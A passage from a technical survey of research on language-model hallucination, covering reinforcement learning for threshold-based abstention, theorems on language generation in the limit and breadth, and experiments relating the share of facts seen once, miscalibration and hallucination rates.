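A model that reports its confidence still needs an outside rule to decide whether to answer or abstain. Wu and colleagues also tried to train the model to make this decision directly. They put a random threshold and the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues in each prompt, and used the score as the reward. This failed because the model abstained about equally often at every threshold, including zero, where it should always answer.

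Wu and colleagues attributed the failure to the noise from so many thresholds. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) traced it to a detail of the training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation. The algorithm generates several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

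That division removes information about the threshold from most groups. If a group has six abstentions and two wrong answers, each abstention gets a value of 0.58 and each wrong answer −1.73 after the division, whether the penalty was 1 or 9. The penalty matters only if the group also contains a correct answer, because the division preserves the relative distances between three different rewards. He and colleagues observed that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

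They therefore left out the division. Without it, a few prompts with high thresholds could dominate training, because the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as t approaches 1. So they multiplied all rewards for a given threshold by (1 − t)ᵇ. This factor is positive, so answering still has a positive expected reward only when the probability of being correct is above t. With b equal to 1, the reward is 1 − t for a correct answer and −t for a wrong one. A model trained with b fixed at 1 failed to distinguish the thresholds, and with b fixed at 0 its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. Raising b gradually from 0 to 1 worked better.

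He and colleagues trained a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters on 30,000 questions from mathematics and HotpotQA, and tested it on eight sets of questions. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. At 0.9, its accuracy was still 9 percentage points below the target.

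When it had to answer every question, the model was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the same base model trained on a right-or-wrong reward. For a larger model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 64.1% and 64.0%. Learning to abstain therefore barely changed accuracy when the models had to answer every question.

He and colleagues also compared their method with that of Damani and colleagues, in which the model states its confidence. They added a rule to the latter that withholds any answer whose stated confidence is below the threshold. They scored both methods at ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9, using the reward with b equal to 1. Stated confidence did better with the small model, averaging 0.235 against 0.214, but worse with the large one, averaging 0.236 against 0.261. Neither approach is clearly better on this evidence. Following a threshold allows finer control,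 because the models that stated their confidence used only multiples of 0.1.

### Questions unlike those in training

Arbitrary facts are the hardest case for these methods. A model asked for a stranger's birthday must recognise that it never learned the date in order to abstain correctly. The model in the birthday example is defined to do this perfectly, but a neural network has to learn to do it, and training on mathematics may not help much.

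Wu and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained model on SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts. It answered 5.8% correctly. Its calibration error was 0.46, compared with 0.82 before training, so some of the skill transferred. Wu and colleagues concluded that models can learn calibration independently of factual knowledge, and noted that the error was close to that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model. But the rule of answering only when confidence was at least 50% led to the right decision on only 54% of the questions. Because the model answered so few questions correctly, nearly all the bad decisions must have been wrong answers given at that confidence, which make up at least 40% of all the questions.

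Another of the paper's methods, which takes the confidence from the critic, a part of the training system that predicts the reward, transferred even less well. The critic had the lowest calibration error on BeyondAIME, at 0.06, but its error on SimpleQA was 0.67.

He and colleagues had included factual questions in their training data, but their models also did poorly on SimpleQA-Verified, a revised version of the test. Across the ten thresholds, the small model's accuracy on the questions it answered averaged 38 percentage points below the target. Its average score was −0.107, compared with −0.213 after right-or-wrong training. The large model scored −0.132, compared with −0.309. Training for abstention roughly halved the negative scores, but a program that always outputs "I don't know" would have beaten both models with a score of zero.

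These models are small, and a larger one might recognise gaps in its knowledge more reliably. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5, without their training, had a calibration error of 0.10 on SimpleQA when asked to state its confidence, which suggests that the failures are not a general limit. Still, the improvements on mathematics are weak evidence of how well a model will abstain on the facts to which the bound applies.

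### Looking the answer up

A system can also avoid errors by looking up facts that its model never learned, which shrinks the missing mass. But when a search finds nothing useful, the model still has the same incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues note that Observation 1 applies to any language model, with or without search, and that search may not help with mistakes such as miscounting letters. *CalibraRL* (2026) reports that a model answering from retrieved documents had a calibration error of 0.318 and gave many wrong answers with a confidence above 0.8. The proposed remedy is again to change the reward, with larger penalties for confident errors and less credit for abstaining on questions that the model usually gets right.

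### What abstention costs the user

People may not want a chatbot that declines to answer half of their questions. In He and colleagues' results, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 reduced the small model's wrong answers from about 26% of all questions to about 10%, and its right answers from about 55% to 41%. The user avoids about 16 errors per hundred questions but loses about 14 correct answers. This is a large improvement if an error does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good, as the threshold of 0.9 implies, but barely an improvement if the harm and the good are equal.

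The trade-off is better at low thresholds. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, He and colleagues found that moderate increases in the threshold removed many wrong answers but hardly any right ones. A user can therefore screen out the least reliable answers with a low threshold, and raise it further only where errors would be serious.

A model can also express doubt without refusing to answer. Kalai and colleagues mention hedging, omitting uncertain details, and asking the user a question. For example, a model too unsure of someone's exact birthday could say it is "sometime in autumn". Kalai and colleagues define behavioural calibration as giving the most useful response in which the model is at least t confident, which covers all of these. A model could also state a numerical confidence, but they find it unnatural for a chatbot to say it is 1/365 certain of a date.

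For long answers, Wu and colleagues trained models to attach a confidence to each step, so that an interface can highlight the doubtful ones. Because their training data showed only whether the final answer was right, they treated the lowest confidence of any step as the confidence of the whole answer, which encourages the model to identify its weakest step. On BeyondAIME, this reduced the calibration error for individual steps from 0.46 to 0.26, with GPT-5 judging which steps were correct. An error of 0.26 is still large, and a biography that mixes common knowledge with obscure dates may be harder to annotate this way than a mathematical solution.

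### Whether developers would change what they optimise

Better scoring rules have no effect if developers continue to compete on the old ones. Kalai and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Index, an annual report from Stanford, which found that tests for hallucination "have struggled to gain traction". They doubt that another such test would help. A single test can discourage a habit like starting every response with "Certainly", because dropping the word does not lower a model's score on other tests, whereas abstaining lowers its score on every test that gives no credit for it. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the established tests to adopt stated thresholds, which requires the people who run leaderboards to agree.

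Experiments by He and colleagues weaken one part of this argument. Their models kept nearly all their accuracy at a threshold of zero, so a developer could train a model to abstain for users and still have it guess on a conventional test. The two goals conflict only if the model has to behave the same way in both settings.

However, most users will not put a threshold in their prompts, and someone has to choose how the model behaves without one. Conventional tests do not state a threshold either, so a developer who wants high scores on them without special instructions still has a reason to make guessing the default.

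## Avoiding falsehoods versus covering the whole language

A model that outputs "I don't know" whenever its corpus lacks the answer makes no errors about birthdays, but it never states the missing ones. Computer scientists have asked whether avoiding errors always reduces coverage, even for languages whose rules can be learned. They study this question without measuring calibration or counting facts that appear once in the corpus. They define a language as a set of valid strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements. A generator receives examples from the set and must produce new members.

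### A game with an unknown language

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe the task as a game between an adversary and a generator. Both know a finite or infinite list of candidate languages, each containing infinitely many strings. The adversary secretly picks one candidate, K, and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string in K eventually appears. After each one, the generator outputs a string the adversary hasn't yet revealed. The generator generates from K in the limit if, after some finite number of steps, all its outputs belong to K. It gets no feedback on whether its outputs are valid. It can check whether a string belongs to a particular candidate, but it doesn't know which candidate is K.

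Suppose the strings are integers, and K is either all integers or all integers from −n upward, for some n ≥ 0. A generator that always outputs a positive number larger than any on the list never errs, whichever of these sets K is, but it never outputs a negative number. A generator that draws from all integers could cover everything, but if K starts at −5, infinitely many of its possible outputs are invalid.

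Mark Gold, who introduced this kind of game in 1967, set the learner the harder task of naming K. The learner succeeds if its guesses are right from some step onward. In the integer example, the adversary can always prevent this. It lists 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 upward". If the learner never makes this guess, it fails, because the adversary can keep going and list exactly that language. Once the learner makes the guess, the adversary lists −1 and resumes counting upward from where it stopped until the learner guesses "from −1 upward", then lists −2, and so on. If the learner makes the expected guess every time, the adversary lists every integer, so K is the set of all integers and the learner has named a wrong language infinitely often.

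In 1980, Dana Angluin determined which collections of candidate languages a learner can identify. Each candidate must have a finite "tell-tale" set of strings that no smaller candidate inside it fully contains, and there must be a procedure for finding this set. For example, if the candidates are the set of all integers and every set of integers from some number upward, the set of all integers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of integers has a lowest number and the smaller candidate starting at that number contains the whole finite set. Most infinite collections of interest fail Angluin's test. Even the regular languages fail it, although a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise any one of them.

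Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is much easier than identification. A single algorithm generates in the limit from every countable collection of candidate languages (one whose languages can be arranged in a list).

### Generating without knowing the language

A generator may output invalid strings forever if it tries the candidates in order, generating from each until a listed string contradicts it. If a candidate that contains all of K plus other strings comes before K, no string from K ever contradicts it, so the generator never moves on to K.

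Kleinberg and Mullainathan call a candidate critical if it contains every string listed so far and lies inside every earlier candidate that also contains them. Critical candidates are therefore nested, each inside those before it. K itself becomes critical after finitely many steps and then remains so. Only finitely many candidates come before K, and each one that doesn't contain all of K is ruled out once the adversary lists a string it lacks.

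At step t, the generator examines the first t candidates and outputs a new string from the last critical one. From some step onward, K is among the critical candidates, so the last one is either K or a subset of K, and every output from then on is valid. An algorithm cannot directly check whether one infinite language lies inside another, so the computable version compares growing finite portions of them.

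The generator never identifies which of the nested candidates is K, so it avoids falsehoods by choosing the smallest it has found. In the integer example, with the set of all integers first on the list of candidates, the last critical candidate soon becomes the one that starts at the lowest number listed so far. The generator therefore never outputs anything below that number, even if K is the set of all integers.

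Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the generator's early errors, made while its candidate language is still too large, to hallucination. They compare its later narrowness to mode collapse, in which an image generator produces only a few kinds of picture. They left open whether every algorithm has to give up breadth in this way.

### The theorem on breadth

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024; presented at STOC 2025) answers the question for a large class of generators. It replaces the adversary's list with n random draws from a distribution whose support, the set of strings with positive probability, is exactly K. An algorithm turns these draws into a generator, which is also a distribution over strings.

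An algorithm is consistent if the probability that its support contains only unseen strings of K approaches 1 as n grows. It has breadth if the probability that its support contains all unseen strings of K approaches 1 as n grows. An algorithm without breadth suffers from mode collapse. For an algorithm to have both properties, its support must eventually match the unseen part of K exactly.

Kalavasis and colleagues proved that if a learner cannot identify the candidates in the limit, no algorithm in their class achieves both consistency and breadth. An algorithm can still achieve consistency alone for these candidates, with a failure probability that shrinks exponentially in n. If a learner can identify the candidates, an algorithm can achieve both, with a failure probability that shrinks almost exponentially.

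The theorem covers every generator for which some program can decide whether a given string is in the generator's support. This includes any system that produces text token by token, using finite computation per token. The program runs the model on the string and checks that each token has positive probability. Transformers qualify, even with sampling methods that set the probability of unlikely tokens to zero, and so do models that call other software.

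The proof turns such a generator into a learner. Valid examples alone never rule out a candidate that is too large. But if the generator has consistency and breadth, a string that is in neither the sample nor the support is almost certainly not in K. The program that checks the support therefore supplies negative examples, and Gold showed that positive and negative examples together are enough to identify any countable collection. A learner could then use the generator to identify candidates that no learner can identify, which would be a contradiction.

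Most of the technical work deals with the random draws, which might have made identification easier than an adversary's list does. Kalavasis and colleagues strengthened a 1988 result of Angluin to show that, when the candidates are non-identifiable, every learner has some distribution on which it errs infinitely often with probability at least 1/3. They then showed that if a learner's probability of error settled below 1/2, combining its guesses on separate batches of data would produce a learner that almost certainly stopped making errors. That would contradict the first result, so no such learner can exist.

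For the integers, the adversary's strategy against a learner also works directly against a generator that aims for breadth. The adversary lists 0, 1, 2 and so on until the generator's support is exactly the unlisted integers from 0 upward. It then adds −1 and continues until the support starts at −1, and so on. If the generator always adapts, the adversary lists every integer, but the support omits almost all the negative numbers infinitely often.

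These definitions depend only on which strings a generator can produce, not how often it produces them. An ordinary language model, which gives every string some positive probability, therefore has breadth but is inconsistent, no matter how rarely it errs.

The theorem may imply little in practice, as the integer example shows. Suppose a generator covers every integer from the lowest number in its sample upward. It never errs, but it lacks breadth if K is the set of all integers. The chance that the next random draw is lower than all n draws so far is on average at most 1/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the lowest. After a million draws, the generator would therefore miss, on average, less than one in a million of the source's later draws.

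### Weaker forms of breadth

*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) constructs a collection of languages for which no generator of any kind achieves breadth. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) then drops the requirement that a program can check the support, and shows that for any countable collection, a generator can match K exactly if and only if a learner can identify K.

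They also considered approximate breadth, which allows the generator to omit finitely many valid strings. For some collections, approximate breadth is possible even though exact breadth is not. Suppose the candidates are the set of all positive integers and every set that lacks exactly one of them. No finite list shows whether a number is missing from K or just hasn't been listed yet, so a learner cannot identify K, and exact breadth is impossible. But after t steps, a generator can take all unlisted integers above t as its support. Once t reaches the missing number, the generator makes no more errors, and it only ever omits finitely many valid numbers.

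Requiring only approximate breadth does not help in the example with the negative numbers, because a support that starts at −5 omits infinitely many integers. Kalavasis and colleagues found that approximate breadth also cannot be achieved for the regular languages, so the weaker requirement does not change the result for most collections of interest.

The generator that handles a single missing number has to keep changing its support forever. If a generator's support must eventually stop changing, approximate breadth is again possible only when a learner can identify K. Kalavasis and colleagues compare this stability requirement to practices such as early stopping, which limit how much a model changes as it sees more data.

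Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei proposed a measure of breadth that gives a much more favourable result. They fix an order for all strings and ask what share of K the generator outputs at some point in the game. The lower density is the share of the first N strings of K that the generator is sure to reach as N grows. On some collections, the original algorithm of Kleinberg and Mullainathan covers a share of zero. According to *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026), Kleinberg and Wei later found an algorithm that makes only finitely many errors and achieves a lower density of 1/2 on every countable collection. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary may list the other half before the generator gets to it.

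The integer example shows how a generator can cover negative numbers and still stop making errors. Whenever the adversary lists a new lowest number, the generator outputs the number just below it. Otherwise, it outputs an unlisted number above the lowest. If K starts at −n, the generator errs exactly once, when the adversary lists −n. If K is the set of all integers, it never errs, and it outputs infinitely many negative numbers before the adversary lists them.

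This strategy needs an endless list, because each new low is evidence for going a little lower. A model trained once on a fixed corpus gets no such evidence while it generates text. The definitions based on the support after n examples fit that situation better than a density measured over an endless game.

### Errors at a limited rate

Panigrahi and colleagues allow the generator to keep making errors forever but limit how often it makes them. A generator β-generates if, in the long run, at most a fraction β of its outputs are wrong. Countable collections don't need this allowance, because a generator can succeed on them with only finitely many errors. The new results therefore concern uncountable collections, which are too large for even an infinite list.

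One of their collections uses an infinite tree in which every node has two branches. A node at depth d holds d strings, and K consists of all the strings along one path down from the top. Once the adversary lists one string from a node, the generator knows that the node's other strings are valid and can output one of them. It has to guess only when the adversary lists the last string of a node, and the adversary can then follow a branch that makes the guess wrong.

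The nodes get larger further down, so these moments become rarer. In a million steps, the adversary can complete at most 1,413 nodes, because 1 + 2 + … + 1,414 is more than a million, so at most about 0.14% of the outputs are wrong. This share approaches zero as the game continues, but the errors never stop.

Panigrahi and colleagues vary the size of the nodes and the number of branches to construct, for every β above zero, a collection whose lowest achievable error rate is β. They also show that an adversary can make any generator wrong every time when the collection consists of all infinite sets of positive integers. The adversary always lists a number higher than any that it or the generator has produced.

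Accepting more errors does not always let a generator cover more of the language. Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection on which a generator can stop making errors after finitely many steps but covers a zero share of the language, and allowing errors at any rate would not increase that share. More generally, for every β above zero and every density α from 0 to 1/2, some collection has β as its lowest error rate and α as its highest density. There is therefore no general rate at which a generator can trade falsehoods for coverage. The researchers built these collections for their proofs, and nobody has worked out the corresponding values for natural language.

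A generator can also have a low error rate even when a large proportion of its distinct outputs are false, because it may repeat valid strings that the adversary hasn't listed yet. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore prove the same hierarchies for generators that aren't allowed to repeat themselves.

### Negative examples and feedback

The theorems on breadth assume that the learner receives only valid strings. If the adversary lists every string and labels it as valid or invalid, the learner can guess the first candidate that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate before K disagrees with some label, so the guess eventually settles on K. This is Gold's result on negative examples, and Kalavasis and colleagues use it to show that a learner given these labels can achieve both consistency and breadth for every countable collection. In the integer example, the learner can identify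 K once it has received −5 labelled as valid and −6 as invalid.

Kalavasis and colleagues see this as theoretical support for human feedback in post-training. The support is limited because the theorem assumes that every string eventually gets a label, while people can label only a tiny fraction of a model's possible outputs.

Hanneke, Kalai and colleagues (2018), in *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, had already studied how many validity judgements a learner needs. Their learner receives random valid examples and can ask an oracle whether any other string is invalid. For mathematical formulas, the oracle could be the typesetting software, which rejects a formula with a missing brace. The learner must produce a model that almost never generates invalid strings and covers future examples nearly as well as the best fully valid model in a given class.

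The number of questions depends on whether the learner's own model must belong to that class. Suppose every model in the class outputs 0 half the time and one other number the rest of the time, and only one of those other numbers is valid. If all the examples are 0, a learner restricted to the class has to test the other numbers one by one, while an unrestricted learner can always output 0. Hanneke and colleagues proved that restricted learners can need exponentially many questions, while unrestricted ones need only polynomially many. Coverage is guaranteed only relative to the class, so if every fully valid model in it covers little of the language, the learner's model may too.

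Negative examples are also less informative about arbitrary facts than about integers. Ruling out 3 May as a stranger's birthday still leaves 364 possible dates. Finding the right one by trial and error would take about 180 guesses on average, and knowing it would not help predict anyone else's birthday.

### Comparison with the calibration bounds

| | Calibration bounds | Theorems on breadth |
|---|---|---|
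| Which statements are true | Drawn at random | Any candidate, including the worst case |
| Amount of data | A corpus of fixed size | Grows without limit |
| What a model without errors gives up | Calibration | Breadth |
| What counts | The share of outputs that are false | Whether any false output is possible |
| Role of facts seen once | Their share sets the bound | None |

The two lines of work appear to contradict each other. Das and Srivastava proved that, assuming sparsity and regular facts, innovation (stating something missing from the corpus) and hallucination almost always occur together. If there are a million falsehoods per fact, then with a probability of at least 99.9999%, a model that assigns any probability to new statements also assigns some to falsehoods. But in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game, the generator outputs only new strings, so its innovation rate is 100%, and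 it eventually stops making errors.

The two results differ in what can be inferred about unseen strings from the examples. Under regularity, the corpus gives no hints about them, but in the game the list of candidates does. In the integer example, for instance, if 7 belongs to K, so does 8.

Birthdays are an example of facts without these hints. Suppose there are infinitely many people, each with 365 possible birthdays. The possible sets of true birthdays are uncountable, so the positive result of Kleinberg and Mullainathan does not apply. Whenever the generator guesses the birthday of someone not yet on the list, the adversary can choose a different date for that person. If the generator keeps guessing for the same person, the adversary can list the true birthday before the possible dates run out. Every guess is therefore wrong. If the birthdays are random instead, about one guess in 365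 is right. For arbitrary facts, the worst case is therefore only slightly worse than the average case in the calibration bounds.

Das and Srivastava also compared innovation with hallucination in an experiment where regularity does not hold strictly. They trained six n-gram models, which predict each word from the one to six words before it, on 2,350 short customer reviews. A generated text counted as an innovation if it was not in the training data, and as a hallucination if a judge decided it was not a review. One judge was human and four were language models. For each judge, the hallucination rate closely followed the innovation rate. In a second test on invented biographical records, the two rates were identical, as expected for arbitrary facts.

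The results on reviews may reflect the behavior of n-gram models more than hallucination in general. When an n-gram model departs from its training data, it often produces gibberish that no judge would accept as a review. Modern models can write new, acceptable reviews, so their innovation rate could be close to 100% with few outputs judged invalid. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern models.

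Perfect calibration nevertheless implies breadth in the finite setting of the 2023 bound. Das and Srivastava show that a perfectly calibrated model in this setting gives every true statement a positive probability, because the average for the statement's group is always positive. The converse is false, because the model that outputs "yay" 99% of the time can give every true statement some probability and still be badly miscalibrated. Even a slightly miscalibrated model can lack breadth, since it can omit many rare facts whose total probability is tiny.

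Neither kind of theorem implies the other, but both rely on the fact that different sets of truths can produce the same valid examples. A model that generalises beyond those examples may be right under one set and wrong under another. Both kinds of theorem also allow an error-free model, as long as it stays within what the examples support.

The theorems on breadth do not rule out a model that states all the birthdays of a fixed population of 50 million people without error, because the list is finite and a learner eventually sees all of it. The calibration bound applies earlier, while the corpus is still incomplete.

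In the integer example, the calibration bound gives no limit, because unseen numbers above the lowest listed one are certain to be valid, so regularity fails. The missing mass also shrinks towards zero as the number of random draws increases. Yet the generator cannot cover the language exactly without any possibility of error, however many numbers it has seen.

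## Experiments that vary the share of facts seen once

Unlike the theorems on breadth, the calibration bounds relate quantities that researchers can try to measure. Miao and Kearns, of the University of Pennsylvania, made the first systematic attempt in a 2025 preprint and published a revised version in February 2026. They trained small models on artificial corpora, controlling how often each fact appeared. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the published version and had discussed the work with Miao and Kearns. Their involvement makes a misreading of the theory less likely, but they also had a stake in the result.

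### Film facts and a bigram model

Each fact in the first set of experiments is a line of six entries from the film database IMDb: actor, costar, film, director, genre and year. Miao and Kearns gave each fact a number of copies drawn from a Pareto distribution, a power law with an adjustable exponent, and drew the training sample at random from all the copies. When a few facts have most of the copies, they make up most of the sample and the monofact rate is low. When the copies are spread more evenly, most facts in the sample appear only once. Miao and Kearns also tried normal and Poisson distributions, but these produced only a narrow range of monofact rates.

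The model is a bigram model, which predicts each entry from the one before it. Suppose the sample lists Zendaya as Timothée Chalamet's costar in "Dune: Part Two" and as Tom Holland's costar in a Spider-Man film. After generating "Timothée Chalamet, Zendaya", the model may continue with the Spider-Man film, because it predicts the film from Zendaya's name alone. A generated line counts as a hallucination if it is not on the full list of true facts, which includes facts missing from the sample.

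The published text gives a sample size of 10,000, but one caption gives 5,000. The hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50% as the monofact rate went from 0 to 100%.

### Why a slope of one half does not break the bound

The lower bound on the hallucination rate subtracts the miscalibration, Mis, from the monofact rate, so a monofact rate of 100% requires a hallucination rate of nearly 100% only if Mis is small. Miao and Kearns found that Mis also rose with the monofact rate. At a monofact rate of 100%, a hallucination rate of 50% is compatible with the bound if Mis is at least about 0.44, which is 0.5 minus a sampling error of 0.06 for 10,000 facts at 99% confidence.

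A value that high is plausible for a bigram model. When nearly every fact in a random sample appears once, the source hardly ever repeats itself, so almost all of its future statements will be new. But the model often repeats the sample. It can follow a film that appears once in the sample with only one director, and a run of such entries reproduces a whole line. If half of the model's output is lines from the sample, and the source would almost never produce those lines again, Mis is about 0.5. All the true statements were also copies in the n-gram test by Das and Srivastava in which the innovation and hallucination rates were identical.

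If Mis had stayed at 0.1, the same results would have contradicted the theorem. At a monofact rate of 60%, the lower bound would have been about 50%, but a line with a slope of one half gives a hallucination rate of only 30%. The lower bound rises one for one with the monofact rate only when Mis is constant.

Miao and Kearns also tried n-gram models that look further back, and these generally hallucinated less at the same monofact rate. A model that uses all the preceding entries can only repeat its sample, so it makes no errors. The slope of one half therefore describes the shorter-context model on this data and is not a general relationship between monofact and hallucination rates.

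### A measurable substitute for Mis

Miao and Kearns could calculate Mis because they had chosen the true frequency of every fact. Nobody knows these frequencies for natural text, so Miao and Kearns derived a version of the bound that replaces Mis with an empirical Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

Getting from Mis to a KL divergence takes three steps. The first step groups statements into bins by the probability the model gives them and compares only the bin totals. With the fixed-ratio bins from Kalai and Vempala's appendix, which Miao and Kearns use, Mis is roughly half the sum of |p(B) − g(B)| over all bins B, and the lower bound drops by a further 0.1.

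The second step replaces the unknown p(B) with p̂(B), the share of sampled natural statements in bin B. By the triangle inequality, this changes Mis by no more than the sampling error of the bin totals. With k bins and n statements not used in training, that error averages at most ½√(k/n), or 0.05 for 100 bins and 10,000 statements.

The third step uses Pinsker's inequality, which says that

½ Σ |p̂(B) − g(B)| ≤ √(KL/2), where KL = Σ p̂(B) ln(p̂(B)/g(B)).

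The hallucination rate is then at least the monofact rate minus √(KL/2), the sampling error, and the correction terms of the original bound. None of this requires knowing the true frequencies. KL divergence is also a natural choice because training minimises cross-entropy loss, which equals a KL divergence plus a constant.

The resulting bound is weaker. For example, if 80% of natural statements fall in one bin and 20% in another, while the model's shares are 90% and 10%, the gap between the totals is 0.1, but the KL divergence is 0.044, so the formula subtracts 0.15. If the model never generates anything from the second bin, the gap is 0.2 and the KL divergence is infinite, so the formula gives no lower bound.

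As with δ, the sample must not come from the training data. Otherwise, a model that only repeats its training data would have a KL divergence of zero, and the formula would imply that the model makes errors when it never does.

### Biographies and four small transformers

To test whether the relation extends beyond n-grams, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four transformers: T5-small, T5-large, GPT2-medium and GPT2-large. T5 has separate parts for reading an input and writing an output, whereas GPT-2, like most current chatbots, predicts each token from the ones before it. (The preprint had instead put the facts into the prompts of existing language models, and reported the same relation.)

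The training data consisted of invented biographies with seven attributes: name, birth date, home town, college, subject studied, job title and employer. There were 100,000 possible names but only 174 possible subjects. Four templates varied the wording. Each training set had 10,000 examples, and Miao and Kearns again used Pareto distributions to produce monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%.

They measured the hallucination rate, which is the share of false statements in what the model generates freely, and inaccuracy, which is the share of wrong answers when the model has to complete a prompt such as a name followed by "birthday is". A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, because only the inaccuracy test specifies the person. With fewer monofacts, T5-small learned faster, hallucinated less and recalled facts more accurately.

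The highest monofact rates probably do not measure missing mass. In n independent draws from N equally common facts, the expected monofact rate is about e^(−n/N). Miao and Kearns report generating 10,000 unique biographies, and 10,000 random draws from them would give a rate of at most 37%. A rate of 99.8% requires a much larger pool or a deliberate choice of how often each biography appears. If the frequencies were chosen, a training set could contain each of the 10,000 biographies once and have a monofact rate of 100% with no missing mass. Hallucination might then rise because a small model learns little from a single mention, which is not the mechanism in the theorem.

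Miao and Kearns describe facts seen once as the most vulnerable to hallucination. But Kalai and colleagues use such facts only as a proxy for unseen facts, which a model can get wrong even if it has memorised every fact seen once.

### Repeating examples on purpose

The bound suggests that, at a fixed monofact rate, a model can hallucinate less only by becoming less calibrated. Miao and Kearns tried to make models less calibrated through selective upweighting, which repeats a small, randomly chosen part of the training data. In the bigram models, repeating 312 of 5,000 examples sometimes halved the hallucination rate, and the effects were largest at high monofact rates. The effect on Mis disappeared when they repeated nearly all the examples, because the counts then grew in proportion and the probabilities returned to their original values.

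Miao and Kearns trained T5-small on a dataset with a monofact rate of 27.65%. After two thirds of the training, they began to show the model 5% of the examples ten times as often. Miscalibration rose and stayed high, and the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Inaccuracy dipped and then settled at about its previous level, while in a comparison run without repetition it continued to fall slowly. Miao and Kearns conclude that the method does not compromise accuracy, but the model trained with repetition did not show this further improvement.

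Miao and Kearns attribute the effect to a shift of confidence towards the repeated facts. Arithmetic supports this explanation. If 500 of 10,000 biographies each appear ten times, they make up 5,000 of 14,500 examples, or about a third. A model that generates biographies at these frequencies and gets the repeated ones right would hallucinate about a third less, even if it remained as unreliable about everyone else. Much of the measured improvement could therefore come from the model writing about the repeated people more often. Miao and Kearns warn of this side effect and compare it to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's chatbot that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers had amplified one of its internal features.

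The timing of the repetition mattered, and it mattered differently for the two types of model.

| Model | Repetition late in training | Early | Early and late |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | Less hallucination | Little or no change | Little or no change |
| T5-large | Less hallucination | Little or no change | Little or no change |
| GPT2-medium | More hallucination | Less hallucination | Little or no change |
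| GPT2-large | More hallucination | Less hallucination | Little or no change |

The reduction from early repetition in the GPT-2 models was only 8 to 10%. Miao and Kearns suspect that the architecture explains the difference, and advise developers to time the repetition to suit the architecture. But the T5 and GPT-2 models also differ in their original training data and objectives, so the cause cannot be isolated by comparing four models from these two families.

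The experiments on T5-small compared repeating 5%, 15% or 30% of the examples by factors of 1, 5 or 10. Repeating 15% by a factor of 5 gave the best balance of cost and benefit. In the most favourable settings, hallucination fell by up to 62%, but training cost 2.5 times as much. Repeating the facts seen once might work better than repeating a random selection, but the paper leaves this for future work. It also leaves open whether repetition would harm tasks that depend on rules, such as arithmetic.

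Miao and Kearns argue from these results that developers should reconsider removing all duplicates from their corpora. However, repetition does not reduce the missing mass.

### The direction of miscalibration

The GPT-2 results show that a step meant to induce miscalibration can increase hallucination. This is consistent with the theorem, as is the miscalibrated model that answers every unseen question with "1 January".

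Mis does not depend on the direction of an error. Suppose the missing mass is 20%, and a model gives the same probability to every statement it has seen and a single smaller probability to every other statement. Mis is 0.1 whether the model puts a total of 10% or 30% on unseen statements, but the hallucination rate is about 10% in the first case and about 30% in the second. Only miscalibration that moves probability towards known facts, or towards abstention, reduces hallucination.

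Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, compared the two directions in a bigram model. Each statement combines a person, a food and a place, and 2,000 of the 25,000 possible statements are true. They trained the model on 200 random draws and had it generate 3,000 statements. In one series of tests, they repeated selected examples ten times. In the other, they added random noise to the count of every possible transition. Differential privacy adds such noise to hide the influence of individual examples.

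The noise steadily increased hallucination because it gives probability to combinations that never occurred in training, and 92% of random statements in this world are false. Repetition reduced hallucination only modestly, and more repetition did not always reduce it further. Each of the 25 foods occurs about eight times in the training set, so strengthening the link between a food and a place for one person also strengthens it for everyone else who eats that food. This probably explains why repetition worked less well here than on film facts, where more entries are unique.

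Ramesh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles it had not seen. Without privacy noise, an automated check supported 37.7% of the model's claims about AI topics. This fell to 33.8% with moderate noise and 31.6% with more. The noise also spread the model's probability over more possible next tokens, but it makes facts harder to learn too, so the decline cannot be attributed to miscalibration alone.

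In another experiment, they trained GPT-2 for 15 epochs on invented capitals that appeared between 1 and 60 times per epoch. Without noise, the pretrained model learned even the capitals that appeared once per epoch. Under the two strictest privacy settings, it learned none, although some appeared 900 times in total. The number of mentions a model needs to learn a fact depends heavily on how it is trained, and a model can fail to learn even a fact that is common in its corpus.

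### What a direct test would measure

A hallucination rate that rises with the monofact rate is weak evidence for the bound, because the bound is an inequality. A model that hallucinates 100% of the time at every monofact rate satisfies it without any trend, and a model can show a rising trend and still violate it if the rise is too slow for its miscalibration. Checking the bound requires measuring the monofact rate, Mis and the hallucination rate in the same model and putting all three into the formula, together with the error terms.

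Miao and Kearns had all three quantities in their artificial worlds, but they did not strictly check the inequality. They treated it as an approximation and studied how the hallucination rate changes with the other two quantities. The error terms would also make some checks uninformative. In the food-and-place world of Ramesh and colleagues, there are only 11.5 falsehoods per fact, so at 99% confidence the term for lucky guesses is 26. This puts the lower bound on the hallucination rate so far below zero that no result could violate it.

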